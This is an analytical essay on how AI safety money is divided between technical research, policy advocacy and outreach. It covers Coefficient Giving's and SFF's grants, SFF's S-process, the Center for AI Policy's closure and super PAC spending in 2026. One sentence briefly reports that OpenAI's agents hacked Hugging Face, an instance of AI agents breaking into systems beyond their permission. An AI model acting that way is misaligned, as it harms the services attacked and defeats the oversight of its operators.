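A ranking that holds across groups is still of limited use if people would answer differently when asked again. Most respondents had little time to think about their answers. Alexander suggested spending about 15 minutes on his survey, and the 2024 forum set aside 30 minutes. One attendee called the experience "pretty rushed for such difficult questions" and said many others had also found it very hard. Another felt underprepared and was especially wary of the dollar values for recruits, which people had to make up within minutes.

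Moss replied that the difficulty came mostly from what the organisers wanted to know. It is hard to estimate how many dollars would compensate the community for losing a recruit, however the question is worded. He suggested asking simpler questions, such as whether a cause should get more or less, or having a working group study the questions at length and present its findings to everyone else. A funder can't use answers to the simpler questions to decide how many researchers an advocate is worth.

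A reader of the forum results proposed testing consistency by asking people to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C in separate parts of the survey, then checking whether the answers fitted together. The reader's example used spending on animal welfare, global health and AI, but the method works equally well for policy work, technical alignment research and public outreach.

Suppose a respondent says a policy adviser is worth 3 researchers and a researcher is worth 2 video makers (the numbers are invented). The adviser should then be worth 3 × 2 = 6 video makers. But when asked directly, the respondent says an adviser is worth only half a video maker, a twelfth of the value implied by the first two answers.

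One way to reconcile the three answers is to change each by the same factor. The total discrepancy is a factor of 12, so each answer has to change by the cube root of 12, or about 2.29. Fitting values to the answers by least squares on a logarithmic scale, a method that a reader suggested for similar data, gives the same result.

| Comparison | Respondent's answer | Reconciled answer |
|---|---|---|
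| Policy adviser, in researchers | 3 | 1.31 |
| Researcher, in video makers | 2 | 0.87 |
| Policy adviser, in video makers | 0.5 | 1.14 |

The reconciled answers are consistent, since 1.31 × 0.87 is 1.14. But the respondent originally valued a researcher twice as much as a video maker, and after reconciliation the video maker is worth slightly more. If the direct answer had been 4 instead of 0.5, the adjustment would have been small and the order would have stayed adviser, researcher, video maker.

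An error by a factor of 12 is plausible. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One participant's answers implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33, about a twelfth of that. Another participant took special care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but his answers still implied that one work was 10 times as valuable as another by one chain of comparisons and 50,000 times as valuable by a different chain.

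The six researchers agreed much more on the order of the works than on how far apart they were in value. Their estimates of how many times more valuable the best work was than the worst ranged from about 100,000 to several trillion. Sempere's software prevented circular rankings, so the experiment doesn't show that each researcher would give the same order a second time. The agreement between researchers is more informative, although some of the ordering was easy because the list included both Shannon's paper and a forum comment.

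These results suggest treating large differences in Alexander's survey more seriously than small ones. The 5-point policy improvement was worth about 93 typical policy recruits, and ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to reverse that ranking. The values of 2 for an explainer, 1 for a researcher and 0.7 for a policy recruit are within a factor of three of one another, so their order is much less certain. Taking the median of 50 answers removes some of the error if people err in different directions. But Alexander had everyone compare each good with a researcher, and never explainers directly with policy recruits, so we can't check whether their answers about those two were consistent.

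Comparing every pair of ten goods takes 45 questions, while using one of the goods as a common unit takes nine. Moss agreed that repeated questions would help, but respondents already thought the forum survey was too long, so he would add them only if the organisers dropped other subjects. Comparing all three pairs within a few well-chosen sets of three goods would take far fewer than 45 questions, but it would catch only inconsistency and miss somebody who inflates every answer in the same way. Moss suspected that if the very high values people gave to recruits were misleading, the reason was more likely a wish to give socially acceptable answers than confusion.

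*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes a second experiment, with at least four of the same people, in which researchers valued nine actual policy and technical grants by two methods. They first compared grants in pairs, then built a hierarchy by comparing each grant with a reference grant and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Two of the grants were for policy, one for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford and the other for policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington.

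Five people completed both methods, giving 45 pairs of estimates with a 90% range for each estimate. In 19 of the 45 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap. These mismatches were about as common for policy grants (4 of 10) as for other grants (15 of 35). One researcher had one mismatch in nine pairs, while another had six. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, which would explain some of the mismatches without any change in how people ranked the grants. Still, the mismatches occurred even though these participants spent two or three hours on the exercise, several times as long as Alexander's respondents had.

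The experiment also shows that a ranking of whole fields can hide large differences between individual projects. One participant attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, which had received about a tenth of the money. That participant would presumably rather fund the right policy project than the average project of any kind, and a survey question about "policy" in general can't record this preference.

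Sempere's own estimate for the Oxford group also changed. He guessed the chances that AGI would arrive before 2030, that a British developer would build it and that the group would improve the outcome. He concluded that the group had lowered existential risk by 0.081 percentage points, but the figures he listed multiply to 0.16. When he replaced them with ranges and changed his mind about the size of the improvement, his estimate rose to 0.52.

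After an hour's discussion, the participants' estimates mostly agreed. All six ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The nine grants were meant to total about 100, so that range would have overlapped with almost any other. Participants may have converged because they learned relevant facts from each other, or because they deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere counted the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy and proposed having a separate group value the same grants independently.

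## How two large funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller and organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient's largest known grants pay for technical research, which the leaders surveyed in February 2026 ranked tenth out of 14. SFF spends more on policy.

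### What Coefficient Giving has committed

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

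Coefficient's yearly totals don't show how it divides its money between research and policy, because they don't cover all its policy grants and it gives no matching total for policy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for charitable grants, counts $409 million in Coefficient's public database for 2025, from a fund for AI and another for global catastrophic risks. Subtracting the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and field-building leaves $58 million, or 14%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of policy spending. The second fund may include work on other risks, and the database is incomplete. It lists only $324.3 million for the whole AI fund in 2025, which is less than the $351 million, and Manifund notes that the 2026 entries omit the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute.

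A rough estimate has to combine the four large grants Coefficient named in 2026 with the policy and outreach grants readers identified in its 2025 list. The table classifies each grant by its recipient's main activity.

| Kind of work | Four named grants, 2026 | Grants identified in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $230 million (75%) | Not counted |
| Policy research | $68 million (22%), if Epoch belongs here | At least 5 |
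| Policy advocacy | None | At least 1 |
| Public outreach | None | At least 1 |
| Field-building | $10 million (3%) | At least 1, for a policy fellowship |

Technical research's share of all Coefficient's AI grants is probably below 75%, because a funder announcing its growth will mention its biggest grants, and technical research can use bigger grants than most policy groups can. The Epoch grant is also hard to classify, because officials, journalists and researchers all use Epoch's data. Still, the $230 million for technical research is almost a quarter of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, so technical research would be a large part of its spending even if it received none of the rest.

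### The count of three policy grants

The 2025 column comes from a dispute on the EA Forum. A writer who wanted donors to support lobbying looked through 158 grants that Coefficient listed for 2025 and found only three for policy. Those three went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, the last for a policy fellowship.

A commenter replied that Coefficient had made more policy grants than this, and named five organisations that had received grants above $1 million: the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Center for a New American Security, the advocacy group Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but said they had mainly been looking for grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. The commenter's examples all seemed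 to be 501(c)(3) charities.

With the correction, the list contains at least seven policy grants out of 158 (4%), counting the fellowship, and one for journalism. The policy share could be higher, since the commenter was not trying to name every policy grant, and it doesn't account for the size of the grants. The original claim about lobbying was more accurate than the count. The writer found only one grant to a large lobbying group, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

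Coefficient Giving has also sought policy projects through an open call for proposals on AI governance. It asked for policy proposals developed "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers", as well as work on AI companies' policies and on technical tools for governance, such as model evaluations and ways to monitor computing power. This is mostly policy research, though some of it could also count as technical research. The deadline in the *Request for Proposals* was 25 January 2026, and governance was not among the calls that Manifund found open in November.

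But Coefficient was also expanding its policy staff. It advertised US AI policy jobs over the summer and by September had hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If staff time limits what Coefficient can fund, this senior policy hire may be better evidence than its past grants of where it expects to increase spending.

### The case for technical research first

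The best argument for putting technical research first is that laws need effective safety methods to require. Congress can order companies to keep dangerous models under control, but if nobody knows how, companies will either break the law or satisfy it with paperwork. Coefficient comes close to making this argument in its governance call, where it asks for technical mechanisms that would make governance more effective or more feasible. The argument doesn't apply to every rule, since a government can protect whistleblowers or make companies publish their safety plans without new science. People who want a halt to AI development need research mainly to check that others are complying.

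Technical research can also use far more money than policy work. The $160 million for Resolution would pay for 32 to 80 think tank grants of $2 million to $5 million each, the size Alexander had in mind. There probably aren't that many good think tanks, while a research laboratory can spend millions on computing power. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries. The ability to spend more would be a poor reason on its own to give research more money than policy, and Coefficient Giving doesn't offer it as one.

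A third advantage of technical research is that other researchers can check its results by repeating an experiment or reading a proof. Funders of lobbying seldom find out whether their money mattered. Kang estimated that $3 million of lobbying changes a bill's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. If bills otherwise pass 10% of the time, a funder would have to compare about 10,000 bills that received the lobbying with 10,000 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 95% confidence level. Neither funder mentions ease of checking as a reason in its announcements. Preferring results that can be checked also has drawbacks. A funder may pay for easy questions over important ones, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

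A final reason to fund technical work is that it gives governments evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, and Congresswoman Jacobs used such break-ins to defend the SAFE AI Act. Coefficient openly gives this reason in its governance call, where it seeks answers to "technical questions that can inform governance decisions". But this is a much stronger reason to fund evaluations and investigations than to fund research that only other specialists will read.

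Coefficient Giving gives different reasons for its growth. It says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, that new donors may soon enter the field, and that organisations need time to expand before then. These are reasons to spend quickly on any kind of work. Tallinn's priorities, as Manifund lists them, include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as safety specifications and controls built into hardware, so he does not put research first.

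### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF uses a procedure called the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Its funders choose between four and twelve "recommenders" to assess the applications, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gives the clearest account of what follows:

1. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the organisation has received a given amount.
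2. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives some money to whichever organisation that recommender's curves rate highest at that moment.
3. The recommenders see the results, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their curves over several meetings.
4. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to decide how much money each one should direct.
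5. The funders make final adjustments and decide which grants to pay.

A recommender from an earlier round described three settings for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between the two. If it is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

*v*(*x*) = *v*₀ × (1 − *x*/*m*)

where *v*₀ is the value of the first dollar, *x* is what the organisation has received from all recommenders so far, and *m* is the most it could use.

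Suppose two recommenders have $600,000 (an invented figure) to divide among a research group, a policy group and an outreach group. Ana favours research and Ben favours outreach, but they agree about policy.

| | Research group | Policy group | Outreach group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: first dollar; most it could use | 10; $500,000 | 6; $300,000 | 2; $200,000 |
| Ben: first dollar; most it could use | 4; $400,000 | 6; $300,000 | 9; $300,000 |
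| Grants if each directs $300,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Grants if Ben directs twice as much as Ana | $200,000 | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| Grants from the average of their curves | $290,000 | $167,500 | $142,500 |

When Ana and Ben direct equal amounts, Ana gives everything to research. Her last dollar there is worth 4 to her, more than the 3.6 she would get from policy. Ben gives only to outreach until it has $100,000. At that point, another dollar for outreach is worth 6 to him, the same as the first dollar for policy. He then splits the rest of his money so that another dollar is worth the same to him in either area, and that value falls to 3.6 by the time he has given everything.

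The policy group receives the least, though both recommenders think well of it. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) averaged the recommenders' curves instead, policy would get more than outreach. SFF deliberately uses a procedure that rewards an organisation for having one enthusiastic supporter. It warns in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that the grants do not especially represent the "average" opinion of the group.

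The amount an organisation says it could spend also affects its grant. Suppose the policy group convinces both recommenders that it could use $600,000 instead of $300,000, while the value of its first dollar stays at 6. Its curve falls half as fast and its grant rises from $120,000 to about $164,000, which puts it ahead of outreach. The earlier recommender thought real applicants benefited from asking for more in this way.

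### Where SFF's money went in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million for 88 applications in 2025. One reader who sorted the recipients by cause estimated that about $29 million was for AI and most of the rest was for biosecurity. The table below sorts SFF's full list by each organisation's main activity. The last column covers the $3.6 million directed by an artificial recommender, which SFF created by averaging the other recommenders' curves.

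| Main activity | Amount | Share of total | Share for averaged recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research, such as RAND and GovAI | $7.8 million | 23% | 26% |
| Technical research, such as FAR.AI and METR | $6.9 million | 20% | 34% |
| Policy advocacy, such as the AI Policy Institute | $3.5 million | 10% | 5% |
| Field-building, such as MATS | $2.6 million | 7% | 4% |
| Public outreach, such as the Tarbell Center | $2.0 million | 6% | 15% |
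| AI Futures Project, MIRI and Palisade | $4.8 million | 14% | 10% |
| Biosecurity, other causes and unclear cases | $6.9 million | 20% | 6% |

Three organisations have their own row because their work is too mixed to classify. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, MIRI now works on policy and public communication, and Palisade runs experiments partly to show the public and officials what AI can do. They matter to the result because they received three of the six largest recommendations.

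Policy research and advocacy together received $11.3 million, about 1.6 times as much as technical research. Technical research received as much only if all three mixed organisations count as research, which would be wrong for MIRI at least. Outreach alone received little, but its total could be as high as $6.8 million if the mixed organisations count as outreach instead. About $9.7 million of the money was pledged to match donations that the recipients still had to raise from others.

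The averaged recommender gave 34% to technical research and 31% to policy. So part of policy's lead in the full results may come from a few enthusiasts whom Tallinn trusted with a lot of money. But if the averaged recommender took turns with the real ones, as the procedure implies, it would have skipped organisations that enthusiasts had already funded, so its choices don't show how the average recommender would have spent the full $34.3 million.

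SFF's recommenders worked in three groups, whose support for MIRI was extremely uneven. Of the $1.61 million MIRI received, $1.56 million came from the three people in the group concerned with freedom, and $46,000 came from the main group of six. This gap may not reflect a disagreement about MIRI's merits, because two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and in at least one earlier round recommenders couldn't fund organisations where they had a conflict of interest.

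Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the same curves to calculate where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone, which is much closer to measuring marginal value. Of the extra $15 million, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $1.21 million, more than any other organisation, and MIRI would have received $160,000. In the actual round, the recommended grant to MIRI was almost three times as large as the one to METR, so a donor who used those grants to decide which of the two should get the next donation would have chosen the wrong one by the recommenders' own judgement.

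The same calculation narrows the gap between policy and research. Recognisable policy organisations would have received about $4.0 million of the extra $15 million, and technical research organisations about $3.6 million. These figures are too close to rank, especially since METR alone accounts for a third of the research figure. The recommenders gave more to policy overall, but the next dollar was worth about the same in either field according to their curves.

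### What else shapes the grants

Coefficient says that staff time is its main limit on doing more. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, so a $1 billion budget comes to about $23 million per person. In a spring 2026 recruitment post, a senior grantmaker said that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

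A grantmaker can distribute $30 million by making two grants of $15 million, or six to 15 grants to think tanks that want $2 million to $5 million each. At SFF's 2025 average of $390,000, the same amount would take 77 grants. A small grant can need almost as much investigation as a large one, so a shortage of grantmakers pushes money towards organisations that can spend a lot, which are often technical laboratories. A grantmaker who thought policy and research equally valuable per dollar could still give most of the money to research.

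The shortage also puzzled Alexander, who asked why Coefficient needed more grantmakers when SFF managed with temporary ones. The senior grantmaker replied that an organisation Coefficient likes may still be short of money because it wants a wider range of donors, has only recently found new uses for money, or is waiting its turn for a review. Its extra projects may also be good but less good than others Coefficient could fund. The grantmaker added that the new staff would spend much of their time deciding what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes longer than judging applications.

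This reply explains many individual gaps, but it makes grants a less reliable guide to how a funder ranks the work. Outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient rejected a group or never had time to consider it. Alexander's argument also has some force, since SFF made 88 recommendations in 2025 with 12 part-time recommenders. Each approach could be right for different kinds of work. Giving more to a known laboratory may be easy, while starting an advocacy group in a country that has none may take a grantmaker months.

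Some kinds of work also lack applicants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff say that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to see. Their first example is policy development, advising and advocacy in important but neglected countries. At least in those countries, low spending on policy doesn't reflect a low opinion of it. The same could be true of technical research that nobody proposes. Granted AI, a grant directory, lists a call in which Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety and was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

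Legal limits hold back lobbying more than other policy work. Tax rules favour gifts to charities, and US private foundations have to follow extra procedures when they give to 501(c)(4) organisations. But these rules can't fully explain funders' choices, since in 2025 SFF recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and $289,000 for the charity itself.

Reputation probably matters as well. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that Coefficient, then still called Open Philanthropy, had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF recommended $777,000 for that think tank later in the year. Coefficient also tries to avoid appearing to profit from the policies it pays people to promote. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI companies, it gives its stake to a malaria charity by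 default.

SFF's main round grew to $63.1 million in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and provided $29.0 million of the total, so the two funders' choices in 2026 are less independent than they were in 2025. The company that runs SFF's process declined to handle some grants that recommenders had supported, saying it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Such a rule affects campaigners far more often than laboratories, so it can lower spending on advocacy and outreach even when the recommenders rate them highly.

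Even without outside limits, a few people's decisions can greatly change how a funder divides its money. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn both made grants on the advice of the same six recommenders. About 90% of the institute's $1.5 million went to three policy organisations, while Tallinn's money also went to several technical laboratories, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. A single large grant can also change the split. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI.

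More money is likely to make the shortage of grantmakers worse. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If those donations arrive faster than funders can hire, well-known organisations that can use large grants will have the advantage, even if the donors would prefer to fund more policy work.

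## The argument for advocacy and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

Some advocates think large funders spend too little on lobbying, and that this is one of the field's most serious mistakes. Dickens made this case at length in his 2025 review for Rethink Priorities. He had three months and no background in policy, so he narrowed a very wide brief to two subjects: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and AI's effects on animals. His top two ideas on existential risk were to talk to policymakers about it and to write bills they could sponsor.

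Dickens's argument has three main premises: research reduces risk only if governments or companies adopt the results; advocacy receives much less money than research; and many different policies would help, so donors can fund advocacy now and leave the choice of policies for later. He also assumes that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, and he thinks there is a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five years. He argues that, with so little time, scholars may not agree on how to govern AI until it is too late.

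### Does research depend on advocates?

Laws depend on research as much as research depends on laws, so the first premise doesn't show which kind of work should come first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing safety methods would remove 60% of the risk if every developer used them, and that there is a 10% chance of a law that makes them do so. The expected reduction is 6% of the risk (0.6 × 0.1). Advocates who raise the chance of the law by 5 percentage points add 3 points to that reduction, while researchers who make the methods 5 points more effective add only 0.5. If the methods would remove only 10% of the risk and the law had a 60% chance, the research would add 3 points and the advocacy 0.5.

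Dickens believes that researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment, which on this model is a reason to fund more research. His argument still holds because the policy he most wants, a moratorium on frontier AI development, doesn't need a solution to alignment. The first premise therefore supports campaigning to stop or slow AI more than campaigning to make safety methods compulsory. Companies also adopt some research when no law requires it, for instance when a monitoring method makes their products more reliable.

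### Is advocacy neglected?

Dickens relied on rough estimates for the second premise, including the ratio of three governance researchers to every advocate. He added that AI companies widen the gap because they fund a good deal of safety research but mostly lobby against safety rules.

A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that closed in 2025, later estimated separately that fewer than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. The employee's best guess, allowing for unlisted grants, was about $20 million a year out of $800 million, or 2.5%, though anything from 1% to 15% seemed possible. Even at 15%, advocacy would receive much less money than research.

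A small budget is a good sign only if other donors stayed away for reasons unrelated to results, such as tax rules. It is a warning if they stayed away because they thought most advocates were ineffective or harmful. A shortage of advocates could also explain the small budget, but there is some evidence against this. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts reported seeing only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in six to 12 months of looking.

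### Can the choice of policies wait?

Dickens points out that governments could require safety tests, restrict the training of large models, monitor chips and control exports all at once. He isn't very worried about imperfect laws, because legislators can improve them. Early environmental protections, for example, were weak, and later ones were stronger. He looked briefly at historical cases and concluded that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not, though he also found examples of the opposite.

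The third premise is the weakest, because AI safety advocates disagree about whether some proposals, such as the federal bills that would override state laws, would help at all. Dickens himself considers which policies an organisation supports when he donates, rather than leaving that choice for later. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), he worries that AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress for safety rules, uses language that seems to encourage an arms race with other countries. He tentatively prefers ControlAI, partly because it is the only lobbying organisation on his list that advocates a pause. He also thinks that "soft" safety regulations probably won't prevent extinction, and asks how useful weak ones are.

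A narrower version of the premise is easier to defend. Whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting would help people find out what AI companies are doing, which is useful whether they later want a moratorium, a licensing system or only modest rules. A donor can therefore support these measures before deciding how strictly AI should be regulated. The same argument doesn't apply to a bill that trades away state laws, or to export controls if the donor thinks they will accelerate a race.

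By November 2025 Dickens was less hopeful than his report might suggest, writing that he saw no feasible plan for preventing extinction, whether through technical research, moderate regulation or a pause. He called advocacy for a global ban the "least-bad" plan but admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He was therefore choosing among plans he considered unlikely to work, and someone slightly more optimistic about technical research could rank it above advocacy.

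### What the Center for AI Policy did

CAIP had tried both of Dickens's top ideas. It wrote a model bill under which the government would license advanced AI systems after independent audits. The bill also covered hardware security, legal liability and emergency powers. Because Congress was unlikely to pass such an ambitious bill, CAIP also drafted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

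In about two years, the Center for AI Policy's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. The center also held a day of demonstrations where AI safety teams showed officials some of the risks. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power and another that protected safety officials' financial independence. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

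The former employee said that nobody really knew whether CAIP had an impact. The accepted edits are the best evidence, but an edit matters only if the bill passes or the edited wording is used in another bill that does.

CAIP's former director, Jason Green-Lowe, put its cost at about $2 million. At the exchange rates from Alexander's 2024 survey, CAIP would have to improve US policy by about 0.031 standard deviations to break even. If each of the three edits would improve policy by a tenth of a standard deviation once its bill became law, the edits alone would justify the cost if the bills had an average chance of passing of about 10%. If the chance was 1%, the edits were worth only a tenth of the cost, and CAIP's meetings and model bills would have to be worth the other nine tenths. CAIP was also building relationships that its staff expected to be useful later, so closing it probably wasted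 some of what donors had already spent.

### Why it closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed because it ran out of money. A former employee named three likely causes: CAIP may not have been very effective, funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, and the funding system favoured research.

The first cause was internal. CAIP lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The employee originally put more of the blame on funders, but gave these internal problems more weight after several people who knew the funding system said CAIP's mistakes were the main problem.

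The employee still thought funders' standards were too high. Few funders opposed all advocacy, but many worried that a weak group would use up officials' time or do lasting damage. The employee also said grantmakers had mostly worked in research and so tended to prefer it, and that they favoured projects with quick, concrete results. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, while none led directly to advocacy.

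Green-Lowe claimed that major AI safety funders judged governance grants informally, without written scoring systems, and so couldn't know whether they were choosing the best ones. He looked up the staff of five funders and found nobody with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism.

He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which written rules set how many points each result earned. A housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scoring systems, though they would be able to overrule a score if they explained why.

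Green-Lowe and the employee both had an obvious reason to think funders had made a mistake. But Green-Lowe published the emails in which funders rejected CAIP, so readers can see some of their reasoning.

Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, praised CAIP's policy ideas and said the group's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it doubted CAIP's political skill and said the group didn't meet its especially high standard for 501(c)(4) groups. It explained that political sensitivities and the tax rules left such groups with few donors, and that several other advocacy organisations were also doing good work, so it had to choose between them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, likewise said its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities in AI policy.

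Funders had some formal criteria, so the claim that they had none is too strong. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but judged them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, scored applications from −5 to +5 and had recently approved those that averaged above 2.9. SFF, which had previously funded CAIP, used numerical curves. These funders lacked a published explanation of how an applicant earned a given score.

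Some grantmakers defended the informal approach. One feared that if funders scored groups on how many congressional meetings they held, the groups would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, just as he had once both counted shelters' beds and checked that they were clean. But meetings are harder to assess than beds, because nobody can observe how much a meeting lowered the risk of extinction.

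Another grantmaker once suggested measuring projects in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to make correctly. Green-Lowe argued that if grantmakers couldn't estimate a project's value even roughly, they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. But working out which category is most effective requires the same kind of estimate. Written criteria would make decisions easier to check and help applicants plan, but they wouldn't settle whether advocacy is better than research.

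### The 2026 case for giving to lobbying groups

In 2026 the EA Forum writer who had counted Coefficient's policy grants urged individual donors to give to 501(c)(4) organisations. Like Dickens, the writer thought research needed laws to back it up, and also argued that regulation would slow AI development and give researchers more time. The writer thought individuals were best placed to fund lobbying because foundations faced legal obstacles to doing so and large funders worried about their reputations.

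The writer contrasted more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. That ratio of more than 300 to one exaggerates the gap in lobbying on AI safety. The industry figure is the total for 11 large technology companies, which also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition, while the $310,000 covers only one of several safety groups. The safety side was still plainly outspent. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund.

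The writer also cited California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after heavy industry lobbying, as evidence that lobbying works. Dickens finds the bill encouraging because it passed the legislature and failed only at the last step. Neither interpretation shows what more spending by safety advocates would have changed.

### What the lost tax deduction costs

From 2026, US donors get no deduction for the part of their yearly charitable giving that falls below 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves top earners at most 35 cents per dollar. If a donor gives *X* to charity and has made no other deductible gifts that year, the cost after federal tax is

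cost = *X* − 0.35 × (*X* − 0.005 × income)

If a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to charitable research, the first $25,000 is not deductible. Deducting the other $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a lobbying group, with no deduction. To break even, each dollar of lobbying must do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of charitable research (1,000,000 ÷ 658,750).

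The tax difference is a modest disadvantage if advocacy is as neglected as its supporters believe. In the example with invented budgets, the next dollar did almost four times as much good in advocacy as in research. Advocacy still comes out ahead after the tax difference, but donors should switch back to research when advocacy's budget reaches about $53 million instead of $80 million.

The handicap varies a lot between donors. If state tax relief saved the same donor another $100,000, lobbying would have to do about 1.8 times as much good. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives only $15,000 gets no federal deduction, so a dollar costs the same either way. The formula doesn't cover gifts of shares, which capital gains tax complicates, and many of the new donors from Anthropic probably hold much of their wealth in shares.

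Donors can also fund advocacy and keep the tax deduction. Dickens lists MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US among the deductible options. PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and organises letters to members of Congress. Most of the money Dickens has set aside for charity is in a donor-advised fund, a type of charitable giving account that can't support political groups.

### The contest in the 2026 midterms

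The same EA Forum writer mentioned a donor adviser's estimate, which the writer had not checked, that donations to politicians and super PACs do about five times as much good as donations to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The November 2026 elections gave some indication of what such donations can achieve.

Two super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, led the spending. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes Leading the Future as favouring light regulation and a single national standard, and Public First as favouring stronger safeguards. Federal Election Commission filings show that Leading the Future received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

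Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, according to Gage. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, so Public First's super PACs had to raise money elsewhere, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
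|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |

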